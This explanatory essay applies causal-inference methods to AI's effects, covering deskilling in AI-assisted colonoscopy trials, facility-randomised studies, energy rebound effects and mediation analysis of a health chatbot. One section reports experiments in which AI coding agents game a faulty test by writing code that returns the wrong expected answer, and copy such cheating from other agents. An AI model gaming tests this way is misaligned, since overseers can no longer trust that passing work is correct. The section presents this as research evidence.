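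*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because they could get that figure from Norway's national register without waiting for laboratory results.

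| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, while the experienced ones didn't improve significantly. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, but this doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

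Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the researchers can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of time. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve during the study, and this improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

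A third study weakens that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period. Over three years, their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high rates continued to improve in unassisted examinations, and the others showed no significant change.

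*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study, which covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, wasn't randomised. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but doctors still found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the researchers argue that these cancers were too large for AI to have made much difference, so the two groups probably differed in ways that nobody had measured. They add that doctors may have learned from the AI and applied the lessons in unassisted examinations. If so, the spillover was beneficial, and comparing the two groups would understate the AI's effect.

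It remains uncertain whether the spillover in colonoscopy is harmful, beneficial or close to zero. The Polish study is enough reason to look for it, but not enough to justify subtracting 6 percentage points from every trial's result.

### Randomising whole facilities

A trial can include spillover by randomising hospitals instead of patients. The US Veterans Health Administration did this between October 2022 and February 2023. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports results from more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices and 97 that didn't.

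| Facilities | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With devices | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| Without devices | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

The difference between the two changes is a gain of about 4.9 points. Unlike the Polish study, this one had control facilities, so a change across the whole network, such as in the kind of patients that doctors referred, would have affected both groups and largely cancelled out in the comparison.

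This estimate corresponds to Hudgens and Halloran's overall contrast, because it counts every examination at a facility whether or not the doctor turned the device on. The overall contrast in the Polish illustration, −4.5 points, has the opposite sign. More frequent use of AI can't easily explain the difference. If the AI had been on for all of the later Polish examinations instead of 53%, and nothing else had changed, the overall contrast would have equalled the total contrast, which was still negative. The software, the doctors and the starting rates also differed. But the US result is much stronger evidence about what happens when a hospital buys the devices, because it comes from a randomised comparison and far more examinations.

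The rise in adenoma detection with the AI device is not evidence that doctors keep their unaided skills. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that about three-quarters of 124 surveyed doctors said they used the device in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. If a doctor almost always has the device on, a decline in her unaided skill barely affects her facility's average. The decline would matter if the device broke or she moved to a hospital without one. Dominitz compares the devices to back-up cameras in cars, which may make drivers more accident-prone in cars without them but may also prevent accidents. Dominitz and colleagues had no data on which examinations used AI, and they leave open whether doctors lose skill.

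Randomising facilities also misses effects that spread from one facility to another. If a doctor works at two hospitals, only one of which has the device, any change in her skill will show up in the control group too. The same is true when a hospital trains doctors who then work elsewhere. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), a report on the US study, cites a warning from an accompanying editorial that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes it away. By then the trainee may have left the hospital in the study.

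Trials can also miss slow effects, because successful trials tend to lead to wide adoption, which removes the comparison group. The Veterans Health Administration used these results to decide to buy devices for all its facilities. That may well have been the right decision, but it leaves no facilities without AI for comparing skills or cancer rates five years later.

The outcome a trial measures matters as well as the unit it randomises. Finding more adenomas doesn't necessarily lead to fewer cancers. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants in which detection increased significantly only in one exploratory subgroup. The increase came mostly from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations. Those examinations take up appointments that other patients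 could have used, which is another possible spillover. Calafiore reports that a large European trial randomising groups is under way and should show whether the devices reduce bowel cancer and deaths from it.

Randomising facilities also takes more patients than randomising individuals, because patients at the same hospital resemble one another and so each adds less information than an independent patient. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of patients per site and *r* is the correlation between patients at the same site. With 500 patients per site and a correlation of only 0.01, researchers need about six times as many patients.

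### Separating spillover from the rest

Researchers can estimate all four contrasts by randomising twice. They could randomly assign hospitals to use AI on no days, half of all days, or nine days out of ten, and then choose the days at random within each hospital. Comparing days with and without AI within a hospital gives the direct contrast. Comparing days without AI at hospitals that use it on some days with days at hospitals that never use it gives the spillover, this time from a randomised comparison. Worse unaided detection at hospitals where doctors use AI more often would be good evidence of deskilling.

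The calculation still assumes that people can affect others in their own group but not people in other groups, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference. Doctors who work at two hospitals would violate this assumption.

Researchers seldom run such trials, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, but they are possible. For *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, researchers randomly varied the share of households in each Honduran village that received a health programme, then chose the households at random. This let them estimate effects on untreated neighbours as well as on participants. Economists use similar designs to measure displacement, as *Interference and Spillover Effects* describes. For example, help with job applications may get one person a job that another would otherwise have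 had. The same problem would arise in a trial of an AI tool for writing applications.

### AI agents that copy one another

Interference also occurs between AI systems that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to cheat on the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

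Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had written in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later.

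This is a spillover, since one agent's cheating changes what other agents do. But the gap between 44% and 2% probably has other causes too. After the first round, an agent's exposure depended on how its neighbours had behaved, and anything that made a whole network more prone to cheating would have made both the agent and its neighbours cheat more.

Other experiments in the series avoid this difficulty because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. In one, the record of teammates' work contained either no cheat or a single cheat labelled as accepted. The single cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, and for two newer OpenAI models, from 17% to 58% (gpt-5.6-terra) and from 44% to 96% (gpt-5.6-luna). The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When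 single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else cheat.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, they limited cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

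Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem also cheated more on a second problem later in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% versus 32%). An evaluator who starts a new conversation for every task could therefore miss the effect, just as a hospital that never switches off its AI could miss deskilling.

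How far these rates apply to agents in commercial use is unknown. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Cheating also depends heavily on the task and the model. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the networks, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Even so, the results show that a model can pass a test on its own and behave very differently in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

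### Energy use

The effects of AI on energy use spread beyond any single hospital or village, because AI companies buy chips and electricity in the same markets as everyone else. There is no second world economy to use as a control group. Analysts therefore rely on life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental burden from the mining of its materials to its disposal. They use its two forms to answer different questions.

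An attributional assessment assigns each product a share of the emissions that occurred. A consequential assessment estimates how much a decision, such as launching the product, would change emissions. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and a chatbot accounts for a tenth of its computing. An attributional assessment assigns the chatbot 10 gigawatt-hours. But if the company shut down the chatbot and sold the freed capacity to another customer, the data centre would still use 100. Any saving would then depend on what that customer would have done otherwise, such as renting computers in another country.

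Only the consequential assessment estimates a total effect, because it compares the world with the product to a world without it. The attributional figure is still useful for dividing up responsibility, since the shares of all the products add up to the emissions that occurred. Consequential estimates don't have to add up to that total, just as ten developers can each truthfully report a small marginal risk when the combined risk is large.

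Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that the debate about AI and the climate focuses too much on data centres and neglects changes in how people and businesses behave. One of their examples is a contract under which Microsoft supplied AI to ExxonMobil to expand oil production by 50,000 barrels a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that this deal alone could add emissions of up to 6.4 times the carbon that Microsoft aimed to remove that year. Microsoft did not include these emissions in its own accounts.

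The employees' figure is an upper estimate of how much an account of data centres alone can leave out. Some of the extra oil would probably have replaced oil from other producers, and Exxon might have expanded without Microsoft's help. Either would make the consequential effect smaller. However, *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that cheaper extraction can raise demand for oil and gas and slow the move away from them, which could add to the deal's effect.

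### Rebound effects

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, so the saving is smaller than expected. The economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when more efficient steam engines made coal so useful that Britain burned more of it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency must improve, and demand for the product must be elastic, meaning that people buy more when it gets cheaper.

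The size of the response determines the result. Suppose that a company halves the energy needed for each answer from its chatbot:

total energy = energy per answer × number of answers

If people then ask for 50% more answers, total energy use falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its old level, and half the expected saving is lost. Twice as many answers would save nothing, and three times as many would raise energy use by 50%. Strictly, only the last case is Jevons' paradox. *Expert Assessment* (2025) treats the paradox and the rebound effect as the same thing, which obscures the difference between a smaller saving and an increase.

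A rebound can also occur in other products. Someone who saves time or money with AI may spend it on a flight. This kind of rebound is harder to trace because the extra energy use appears in a different industry.

AI companies have made large efficiency gains. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the energy used for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell by a factor of 33 in one year. If every prompt had been like the median one, people would have had to send more than 33 times as many for total energy use to rise. But the median does not reflect the most demanding requests, which may use much of the energy. Google expects rising energy demand from AI to make cutting emissions harder.

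Growth in total energy use doesn't prove a rebound, however. Luccioni and colleagues point out that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million AI processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though the processors were becoming more efficient. But demand might have grown anyway because the models had improved. To measure the rebound, an analyst would need to know how many processors customers would have bought if efficiency had stayed the same. Luccioni and colleagues also acknowledge that similar warnings about computing's energy use in the early 2000s proved wrong, partly because forecasters had underestimated improvements in data centres.

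Luccioni and colleagues cite one of the few quantified estimates of AI's effect on its users' emissions. The study, based on Google's data about Google Maps users, found that AI-assisted navigation reduced emissions by an average of 3.4%. The data come from the company that sells the product, and the figure doesn't show how total traffic changes. If easier journeys led people to drive 3.5% further, that would cancel the saving, since 0.966 × 1.035 ≈ 1. Sending a driver down a side street may also slow drivers who don't use the app, or help them by reducing traffic on the main road.

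Luccioni and colleagues contrast this estimate with research predicting that automation in homes and workplaces will increase overall resource use. The two findings concern different activities, so both could be correct. Google could test the navigation estimate by introducing a new routing feature in randomly chosen cities and measuring all the traffic there. That would capture extra journeys and effects on other drivers, but not people's decisions, years later, to move further from work because the commute has become easier.

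## Separating the routes with mediation analysis

Randomising which patients or whole hospitals get access measures a total effect, but mediation analysis is needed to divide that effect between the routes. The division matters most to a developer when the total is small, because a harmful route may be cancelling a large benefit, and blocking that route would then help a great deal.

### The effects in symbols

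For each user, let Y be 1 if she suffers serious harm to her health during the year and 0 if she doesn't. Let M be 1 if she sees a doctor and 0 if she doesn't. Then:

- Y(1) is her outcome with the chatbot, and Y(0) is her outcome without it.
- M(1) is whether she would see a doctor with the chatbot, and M(0) is whether she would see one without it.
- Y(1, *m*) is her outcome if she has the chatbot and somebody sets her doctor visits to *m*. Y(0, *m*) is the same without the chatbot.
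- Y(1, M(0)) is her outcome if she has the chatbot but sees a doctor only if she would have seen one without it.

Averaged over all users, the effects are:

total effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

controlled direct effect at *m* = Y(1, *m*) − Y(0, *m*)

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The last term, Y(0, M(0)), is the same as Y(0), since setting a user's visits to what they would have been anyway changes nothing.

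The natural direct effect goes back to Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and Pearl gave it its present name. To show how it differs from the controlled direct effect, Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if she gets a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on her is zero, because without the drug she would take no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. Its controlled direct effect is also zero if her doctor forbids aspirin, but not if her doctor prescribes it.

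Holding doctor visits fixed blocks the route through them and leaves only the direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed.

### The chatbot in numbers

The figures below are invented. We assume for now that the risks apply to any group of users in the given situation, so it doesn't matter who chooses to see a doctor.

| | Risk of serious harm if she sees a doctor | Risk if she doesn't | Share who see a doctor | Overall risk |
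|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 2% | 6% | 60% | 3.6% |
| With the chatbot | 1% | 4% | 20% | 3.4% |

The overall risks are averages weighted by the share of people in each situation:

without the chatbot: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6%

with the chatbot: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%

We can separate the routes by calculating the risk in two mixed cases. If users had the chatbot but saw doctors as often as they did before, the risk would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%. If they had no chatbot but saw doctors as rarely as chatbot users do, it would be 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%. The effect through each route is the difference between one of these risks and the ordinary risk with or without the chatbot.

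| Effect | Percentage points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.4 − 3.6 = −0.2 | Should the health service offer the chatbot as it is? |
| Controlled direct, everybody sees a doctor | 1 − 2 = −1.0 | Would the chatbot still help if the service gave everybody a check-up? |
| Controlled direct, nobody sees a doctor | 4 − 6 = −2.0 | How much would it help where there are no doctors? |
| Natural direct | 2.2 − 3.6 = −1.4 | How much would it help if a redesign stopped it from changing visits? |
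| Natural indirect | 5.2 − 3.6 = +1.6 | How much harm would follow if users lost the chatbot but didn't go back to their doctors? |

The natural direct effect is the average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how many people would see a doctor without the chatbot: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.4.

These questions also arise outside medicine. Pearl gives the example of a firm considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know the natural direct effect, which is what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. If it instead wants to bluff the competitor into believing that it has made the decision, it needs to know the natural indirect effect.

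An access trial of ordinary size would probably miss all of this. Researchers would need about 133,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.6% to 3.4% at the usual significance threshold. A smaller trial would most likely find no significant difference, even though the skipped visits cause considerable harm.

### Interaction

The two routes don't work independently here, so the natural direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. Their sum is −1.4 + 1.6 = +0.2, but the total effect is −0.2. An analyst who added them to estimate the total would conclude that the chatbot harms its users on balance, when it helps them slightly.

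The missing −0.4 is an interaction: the effect of the advice depends on whether the user sees a doctor. The advice lowers the risk by 1 point for people who see a doctor and by 2 points for people who don't. The chatbot moves 40% of users from seeing a doctor to not seeing one, so its advice lowers their risk by an extra point, which adds 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 to the total effect. Neither natural effect includes this, because the direct effect keeps visits at the level they had without the chatbot and the indirect effect changes visits without giving users the advice.

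An analyst can add the interaction to either route:

−1.4 (direct) + 1.2 (indirect, including the interaction) = −0.2

−1.8 (direct, including the interaction) + 1.6 (indirect) = −0.2

The +1.2 is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), or 3.4 − 2.2. It measures the harm that skipped visits do to people who have the chatbot's advice, so it is the figure relevant to a developer who plans to keep the chatbot and restore the visits. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of introducing something equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of taking it away. In linear systems, the indirect effect of taking something away is exactly the opposite of the indirect effect of introducing it, so the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects.

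The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the effect that equals +1.6 here. Stata's *mediate intro*, a guide to mediation analysis in a widely used statistics program, uses it for the effect that equals +1.2 and calls Pearl's version the "pure" natural indirect effect. Readers of an assessment therefore have to check the formula to know which effect is reported.

Stata's documentation also includes advice from the statisticians Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart about which pair to report. If researchers assume there is a direct effect and want to know whether there is also an indirect one, they should use the first pair. If they assume there is an indirect effect, they should use the second, and if they assume neither, they can report both. For the chatbot, both pairs lead to the same practical conclusion, that the advice helps and the skipped visits hurt.

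### Why "proportion mediated" fails

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by dividing the indirect effect by the total effect. For the chatbot this gives 1.2 ÷ (−0.2), so −600% of the effect passes through doctor visits and 700% doesn't. These percentages can't be interpreted as shares of the total, because the two effects have opposite signs and one cancels most of the other.

The ratio is also very unstable when the total effect is close to zero. If a trial found, by chance, a total effect of +0.1 instead of −0.2 while the estimate for skipped visits stayed at +1.2, the proportion mediated would change from −600% to +1,200%.

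*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that more than a third reported a proportion mediated. In 21 papers the researchers calculated it from fewer than 500 participants, although simulations suggest it is unstable in samples that small. *manymome*, an R package, calculates the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

A recent example is *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness*, which relates people's awareness of disruption by AI to their competence at innovative design. It reports indirect effects of +0.093 and −0.088 through two routes, and describes them as 26.8% and −25.5% of a total effect of 0.347. The two indirect effects sum to 0.0045, about 1% of the total, so someone who saw only the sum would think that neither route mattered. The separate estimates and their confidence intervals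 are informative, but the percentages add nothing to them.

Even when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, the proportion mediated depends on whether the analyst counts the interaction between exposure and mediator as part of the direct or the indirect effect. In Stata's example data, the total effect is −4.78 and the indirect effect is either −3.48 or −4.09, so the mediator accounts for either 73% or 85% of the total.

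### Several mediators

Suppose the chatbot also persuades some users to check their blood pressure at home. Home readings may improve a user's health by themselves, for instance by reminding her to take her tablets, and a worrying reading may send her to the doctor. There are now four routes:

chatbot → health

chatbot → home readings → health

chatbot → doctor visits → health

chatbot → home readings → doctor visits → health

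A path-specific effect is the effect carried by a chosen set of these routes. Pearl defines it by treating each variable as the output of an equation whose inputs are the variables with arrows into it. The analyst uses the input values that would occur with the chatbot for arrows on the chosen routes, and those that would occur without it for all other arrows, then calculates the change in the outcome.

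To isolate the last route, for example, a user's doctor visits must respond to the home readings she would take with the chatbot, while her health responds directly only to the readings she would take without it. A developer might want to estimate this effect to find out whether home readings could restore some of the lost visits. Pearl shows that we cannot estimate such an effect from data, even if the diagram has no hidden common causes. The two sets of readings belong to the same person in two different situations, so nobody ever observes both.

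Adding mediators also adds interactions, which create more ways to divide the total effect. With two mediators that don't affect each other, there are six ways by Stata's count. An assessor may do better to treat the mediators as a group unless the decision depends on one particular route.

### The assumptions

The calculations above treated the risks as known for any group of users, but real data show only what happened to the people who did and didn't see a doctor. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list four assumptions that together allow researchers to calculate natural effects from such data:

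- **Consistency.** A user who has the chatbot and chooses to see a doctor fares as she would have if somebody had assigned her both.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of user has some chance of ending up in each situation. If people with heart disease never skip the doctor, for example, the data can't show what would happen to them if they did.
- **No unmeasured common causes.** Among users with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else influences both access to the chatbot and visits or health, or both visits and health.
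- **Cross-world independence.** Among the same users, whether someone would see a doctor without the chatbot is unrelated to how she would fare with it at any given level of visits.

A total effect needs much less, since random access is enough. The controlled direct effects don't need the fourth assumption.

### Randomising the chatbot doesn't randomise the visits

A coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, but each user still decides whether to see a doctor. People who feel ill are more likely both to see one and to come to harm. The coin toss therefore satisfies only part of the third assumption.

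Imagine a chatbot that has no effect on anybody's health, in a place where doctor visits have none either. Half of the users are frail and have a 10% risk of serious harm. The others have a 2% risk. Without the chatbot, 90% of the frail and 30% of the others see a doctor. With it, 35% of the frail and 5% of the others do. If the researchers haven't recorded who is frail, they will see this:

| | Harm among people who saw a doctor | Harm among people who didn't | Share who saw a doctor | Overall harm |
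|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 8% | 3% | 60% | 6% |
| With the chatbot | 9% | 5.25% | 20% | 6% |

The overall figures correctly show no effect. But the chatbot seems harmful both among people who saw a doctor and among people who didn't. This is because the people who still see a doctor with the chatbot are mostly frail, and many other frail people have joined the group who don't go. The usual calculation gives a direct effect of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.25 = +1.5 points and an indirect effect of −1.5. A developer who trusted these figures would try to fix advice that harms nobody, and might be glad that the chatbot keeps people away from doctors.

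Robins and Greenland showed in 1992 that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased result. If researchers measure frailty before the trial and compare frail users with other frail users, the false effects disappear. But they can do this only for common causes they know about and have recorded.

### The cross-world assumption

The fourth assumption is that the 60% of users who would see a doctor without the chatbot are typical. We relied on it to get the figure of 2.2% for users who keep their old habits, because we gave those 60% a risk of 1%, the average for anyone who has both the chatbot and a doctor. The assumption connects a user's behaviour without the chatbot to her health with it, and we can't observe the same user in both situations.

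Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe how the assumption could fail. Knee replacement surgery improves people's quality of life partly by helping them walk faster. Suppose that a gene damages knee joints and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery, people with the gene walk slowly but have no scars. With surgery, the gene doesn't damage their artificial joints, but the scars lower their quality of life. The gene isn't a common cause of walking speed and quality of life in either situation, so an analyst who checked each group for a common cause wouldn't find one. Yet people who would walk slowly without surgery are more likely to scar badly with it. No one has discovered a gene with exactly these properties, but Andrews and Didelez think it plausible that one exists.

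A causal diagram rules out such a case on some readings but not on others. Pearl's reading assumes that the unobserved influences on different variables are independent, which implies the cross-world assumption in the simple chatbot diagram. On a reading developed by James Robins, the diagram implies only what an experiment could in principle check. Two analysts can therefore agree on the diagram but disagree about whether the natural direct effect can be determined from the data.

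In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) describe the philosophical objection that if an analyst were wrong about a natural direct effect, no experiment on the chatbot, the visits and users' health could show it. People who think that scientific claims must be open to refutation conclude that such an effect is not a scientific quantity. Robins and Richardson reply that the experiments needed to check ordinary causal claims are often impossible or unethical too, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Even with a large trial and perfect records, an assessor would still have to rely partly on judgement for the figure of −1.4.

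### When the system changes a common cause

Home blood pressure readings create another difficulty if doctor visits are the mediator of interest. The chatbot changes how many people take readings, and the readings affect both visits and health. If the analyst ignores the readings, they distort the comparison between people who do and don't see a doctor, as frailty did. If she holds the readings fixed, she leaves out the benefit of the chatbot encouraging people to take them, which is part of the direct effect because it doesn't pass through doctor visits.

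Measuring the readings doesn't solve the problem. The natural direct effect requires a user's health to reflect the readings she would take with the chatbot, and her visits to reflect the readings she would take without it. Suppose that 20% of users would take readings without the chatbot and 50% would take them with it. The 20% might all be among the 50%, or they might all be people who would take readings only without the chatbot. The trial data would be the same in both cases, but the natural direct effect could differ.

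The analyst has several partial solutions. She can still estimate controlled direct effects if she has measured the relevant common causes, but she has to use G-computation instead of ordinary adjustment. G-computation simulates the outcome under each combination of chatbot and visits. If she doesn't need to know about visits alone, she can treat readings and visits as a single group of mediators. She can also recover natural effects if she makes the strong assumption that all the relationships are linear, because the chatbot then changes everybody's readings by the same amount.

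The failures differ in how easily an assessor can notice them.

| Problem | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The advice and the visits interact | The chatbot's effect differs between people who do and don't see a doctor, but unmeasured common causes can produce the same pattern |
| Some kinds of user never end up in one of the situations | Some combinations of characteristics, access and visits have few or no people in them |
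| An unmeasured common cause affects visits and health | It doesn't show, and the false direct and indirect effects still add up to the correct total |
| The chatbot changes a common cause | If researchers measured the variable, it differs between the two trial groups; otherwise it doesn't show |
| The cross-world assumption fails in some other way | It doesn't show, even in an experiment that also controls visits |

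### Randomising the visits as well

Researchers could address unmeasured common causes by randomly assigning volunteers to four groups, with or without the chatbot and with or without a doctor's appointment. In the invented case, the groups would have risks of 1%, 2%, 4% and 6%. Researchers could calculate both controlled direct effects from these risks without assuming anything about who normally sees a doctor.

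Such a trial would be hard to run because no ethics committee would let researchers keep sick people away from doctors for a year. Researchers could only make visits easier for some groups, and many people would ignore the offer. An appointment that a researcher arranges may also do less good than one a patient makes because she has found a lump. If so, the consistency assumption fails. Even if everybody complied, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

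The trial still wouldn't measure the natural direct effect. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising both variables separates the routes only if the variables never interact. The four groups show the average risk in each situation, and an ordinary access trial shows that 60% of people see a doctor without the chatbot. Neither shows how those particular people would fare with the chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same people over the same year twice, once without the chatbot and once with it.

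For many decisions this doesn't matter. If a health service is considering offering the chatbot with a compulsory annual check-up, it needs to compare the 1% risk among people who have both with the 3.4% risk among people who have the chatbot and choose for themselves whether to get check-ups. Robins and Greenland point out that, even with interaction, such a trial can estimate how much of the disease caused by an exposure one could prevent by controlling the intermediate variable.

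### Interventional effects

Another remedy is to ask a slightly different question. The analyst imagines a lottery that hands out doctor visits in the same proportions, instead of giving each user the visits she would have made. The lottery sends 20% of people to a doctor to represent visits with the chatbot, and 60% to represent visits without it. Statisticians call the resulting comparisons interventional effects.

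Nabi and Benkeser define the interventional indirect effect as the difference in outcomes between the two lotteries among people without the chatbot, and the direct effect as the difference between people with and without the chatbot under the 20% lottery. With the invented numbers, the indirect effect is +1.6 points and the direct effect is −1.8 points. The analyst no longer needs the cross-world assumption, because the lottery doesn't depend on what any individual would have done in another world.

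However, these effects describe what would happen under the lottery, and Nabi and Benkeser note that doctors would rarely run one. Sending a random 20% of people to the doctor would do less good than letting 20% go because they have symptoms. The interventional effects may therefore not add up to the chatbot's actual total effect, particularly when the chatbot also changes a common cause, as Andrews and Didelez warn.

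Interventional effects can also show harm through a route that operates in nobody. Suppose that the chatbot stops only healthy people from seeing a doctor, and that visits benefit only sick people. Then no user is worse off because of a skipped visit. But a lottery that ignores who is sick spreads the fall in visits over everybody, including sick people, so the interventional indirect effect is harmful. Running separate lotteries for sick and healthy people would correct this if the researchers know who is sick. Interventional effects are therefore better suited to questions about the general level of visits than to explaining how the chatbot affected its users.

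### Splitting the system into parts

Robins and Richardson looked for an experiment that would give the natural direct effect a practical meaning. They found one implicit in Pearl's example of a manufacturer who wants to remove a drug's side effect. A version without the side effect would be a different drug, and researchers could test it in an ordinary trial.

The idea is to split the treatment into one part that affects the outcome only through the mediator and another that affects it only in other ways. The effects of the parts are called separable effects. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives the example of a cigarette, which one can divide into nicotine and everything else. A chatbot might have a part that informs users about their symptoms and a part that reassures them that they needn't see anyone. A developer could build versions with either part, both or neither,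 and test all four:

| Version | Expected risk of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 3.6% |
| Information only | 2.2% |
| Reassurance only | 5.2% |
| Both parts | 3.4% |

If the split is clean, the trial measures the two mixed cases that were only imaginary before. It also tests a product the developer could release. Such a trial is easier to run for software than for most medicines, since a company can produce a new version of a chatbot by changing its instructions.

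A clean split is hard to find, because a single sentence such as "That rash is harmless" can give a user both accurate information and a reason to cancel her appointment. If the information-only version still reduces visits, its effect is not the natural direct effect of the original. But researchers can check for this by counting visits in each group, and the trial is a valid test of the new version either way.

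The parts don't have to be physical components, because a different treatment can stand in for one of them. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) discusses oestrogen treatment, which lowers testosterone but also affects blood clotting. Other treatments, such as castration, can lower testosterone to the same degree without affecting clotting. Similarly, a printed guide with the same medical content might stand in for the chatbot's information. The researchers would then have to assume that the guide affects health in the same way as that information, which is doubtful if users learn more from a conversation.

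A user may have the chatbot without absorbing its information. *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis* shows that the usual estimate then understates the direct effect of the information itself. If 70% of people with the chatbot absorb the information and nobody else does, the effect of absorbing it is −1.4 ÷ 0.7 = −2.0 points. This assumes that, among people with the chatbot, those who absorb the information are as likely to see a doctor as those who don't. That would need checking, because attentive readers might well be more likely to cancel their appointments.

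### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If an analyst can't justify the cross-world assumption, she can still calculate the range of natural direct effects that fit the data. Suppose she knows the chatbot's risks of 1% and 4% from a trial that also randomised visits. She doesn't know how much the people who would be harmed in each situation overlap with the people who would see a doctor without the chatbot.

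In the worst case, the 1% who would come to harm despite seeing a doctor all belong to the 60% who would see one without the chatbot, and the 4% who would come to harm without a doctor all belong to the 40% who wouldn't. Users who kept their old habits would then have a risk of 5%, and the natural direct effect would be 5 − 3.6 = +1.4 points. In the best case, the 1% all belong to the 40% and the 4% all belong to the 60%, so nobody comes to harm and the effect is −3.6 points. Even with perfect data from both trials, the direct effect could therefore be anywhere from −3.6 to +1.4 points, and its sign is uncertain. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't reflect sampling error, so a larger trial wouldn't narrow it.

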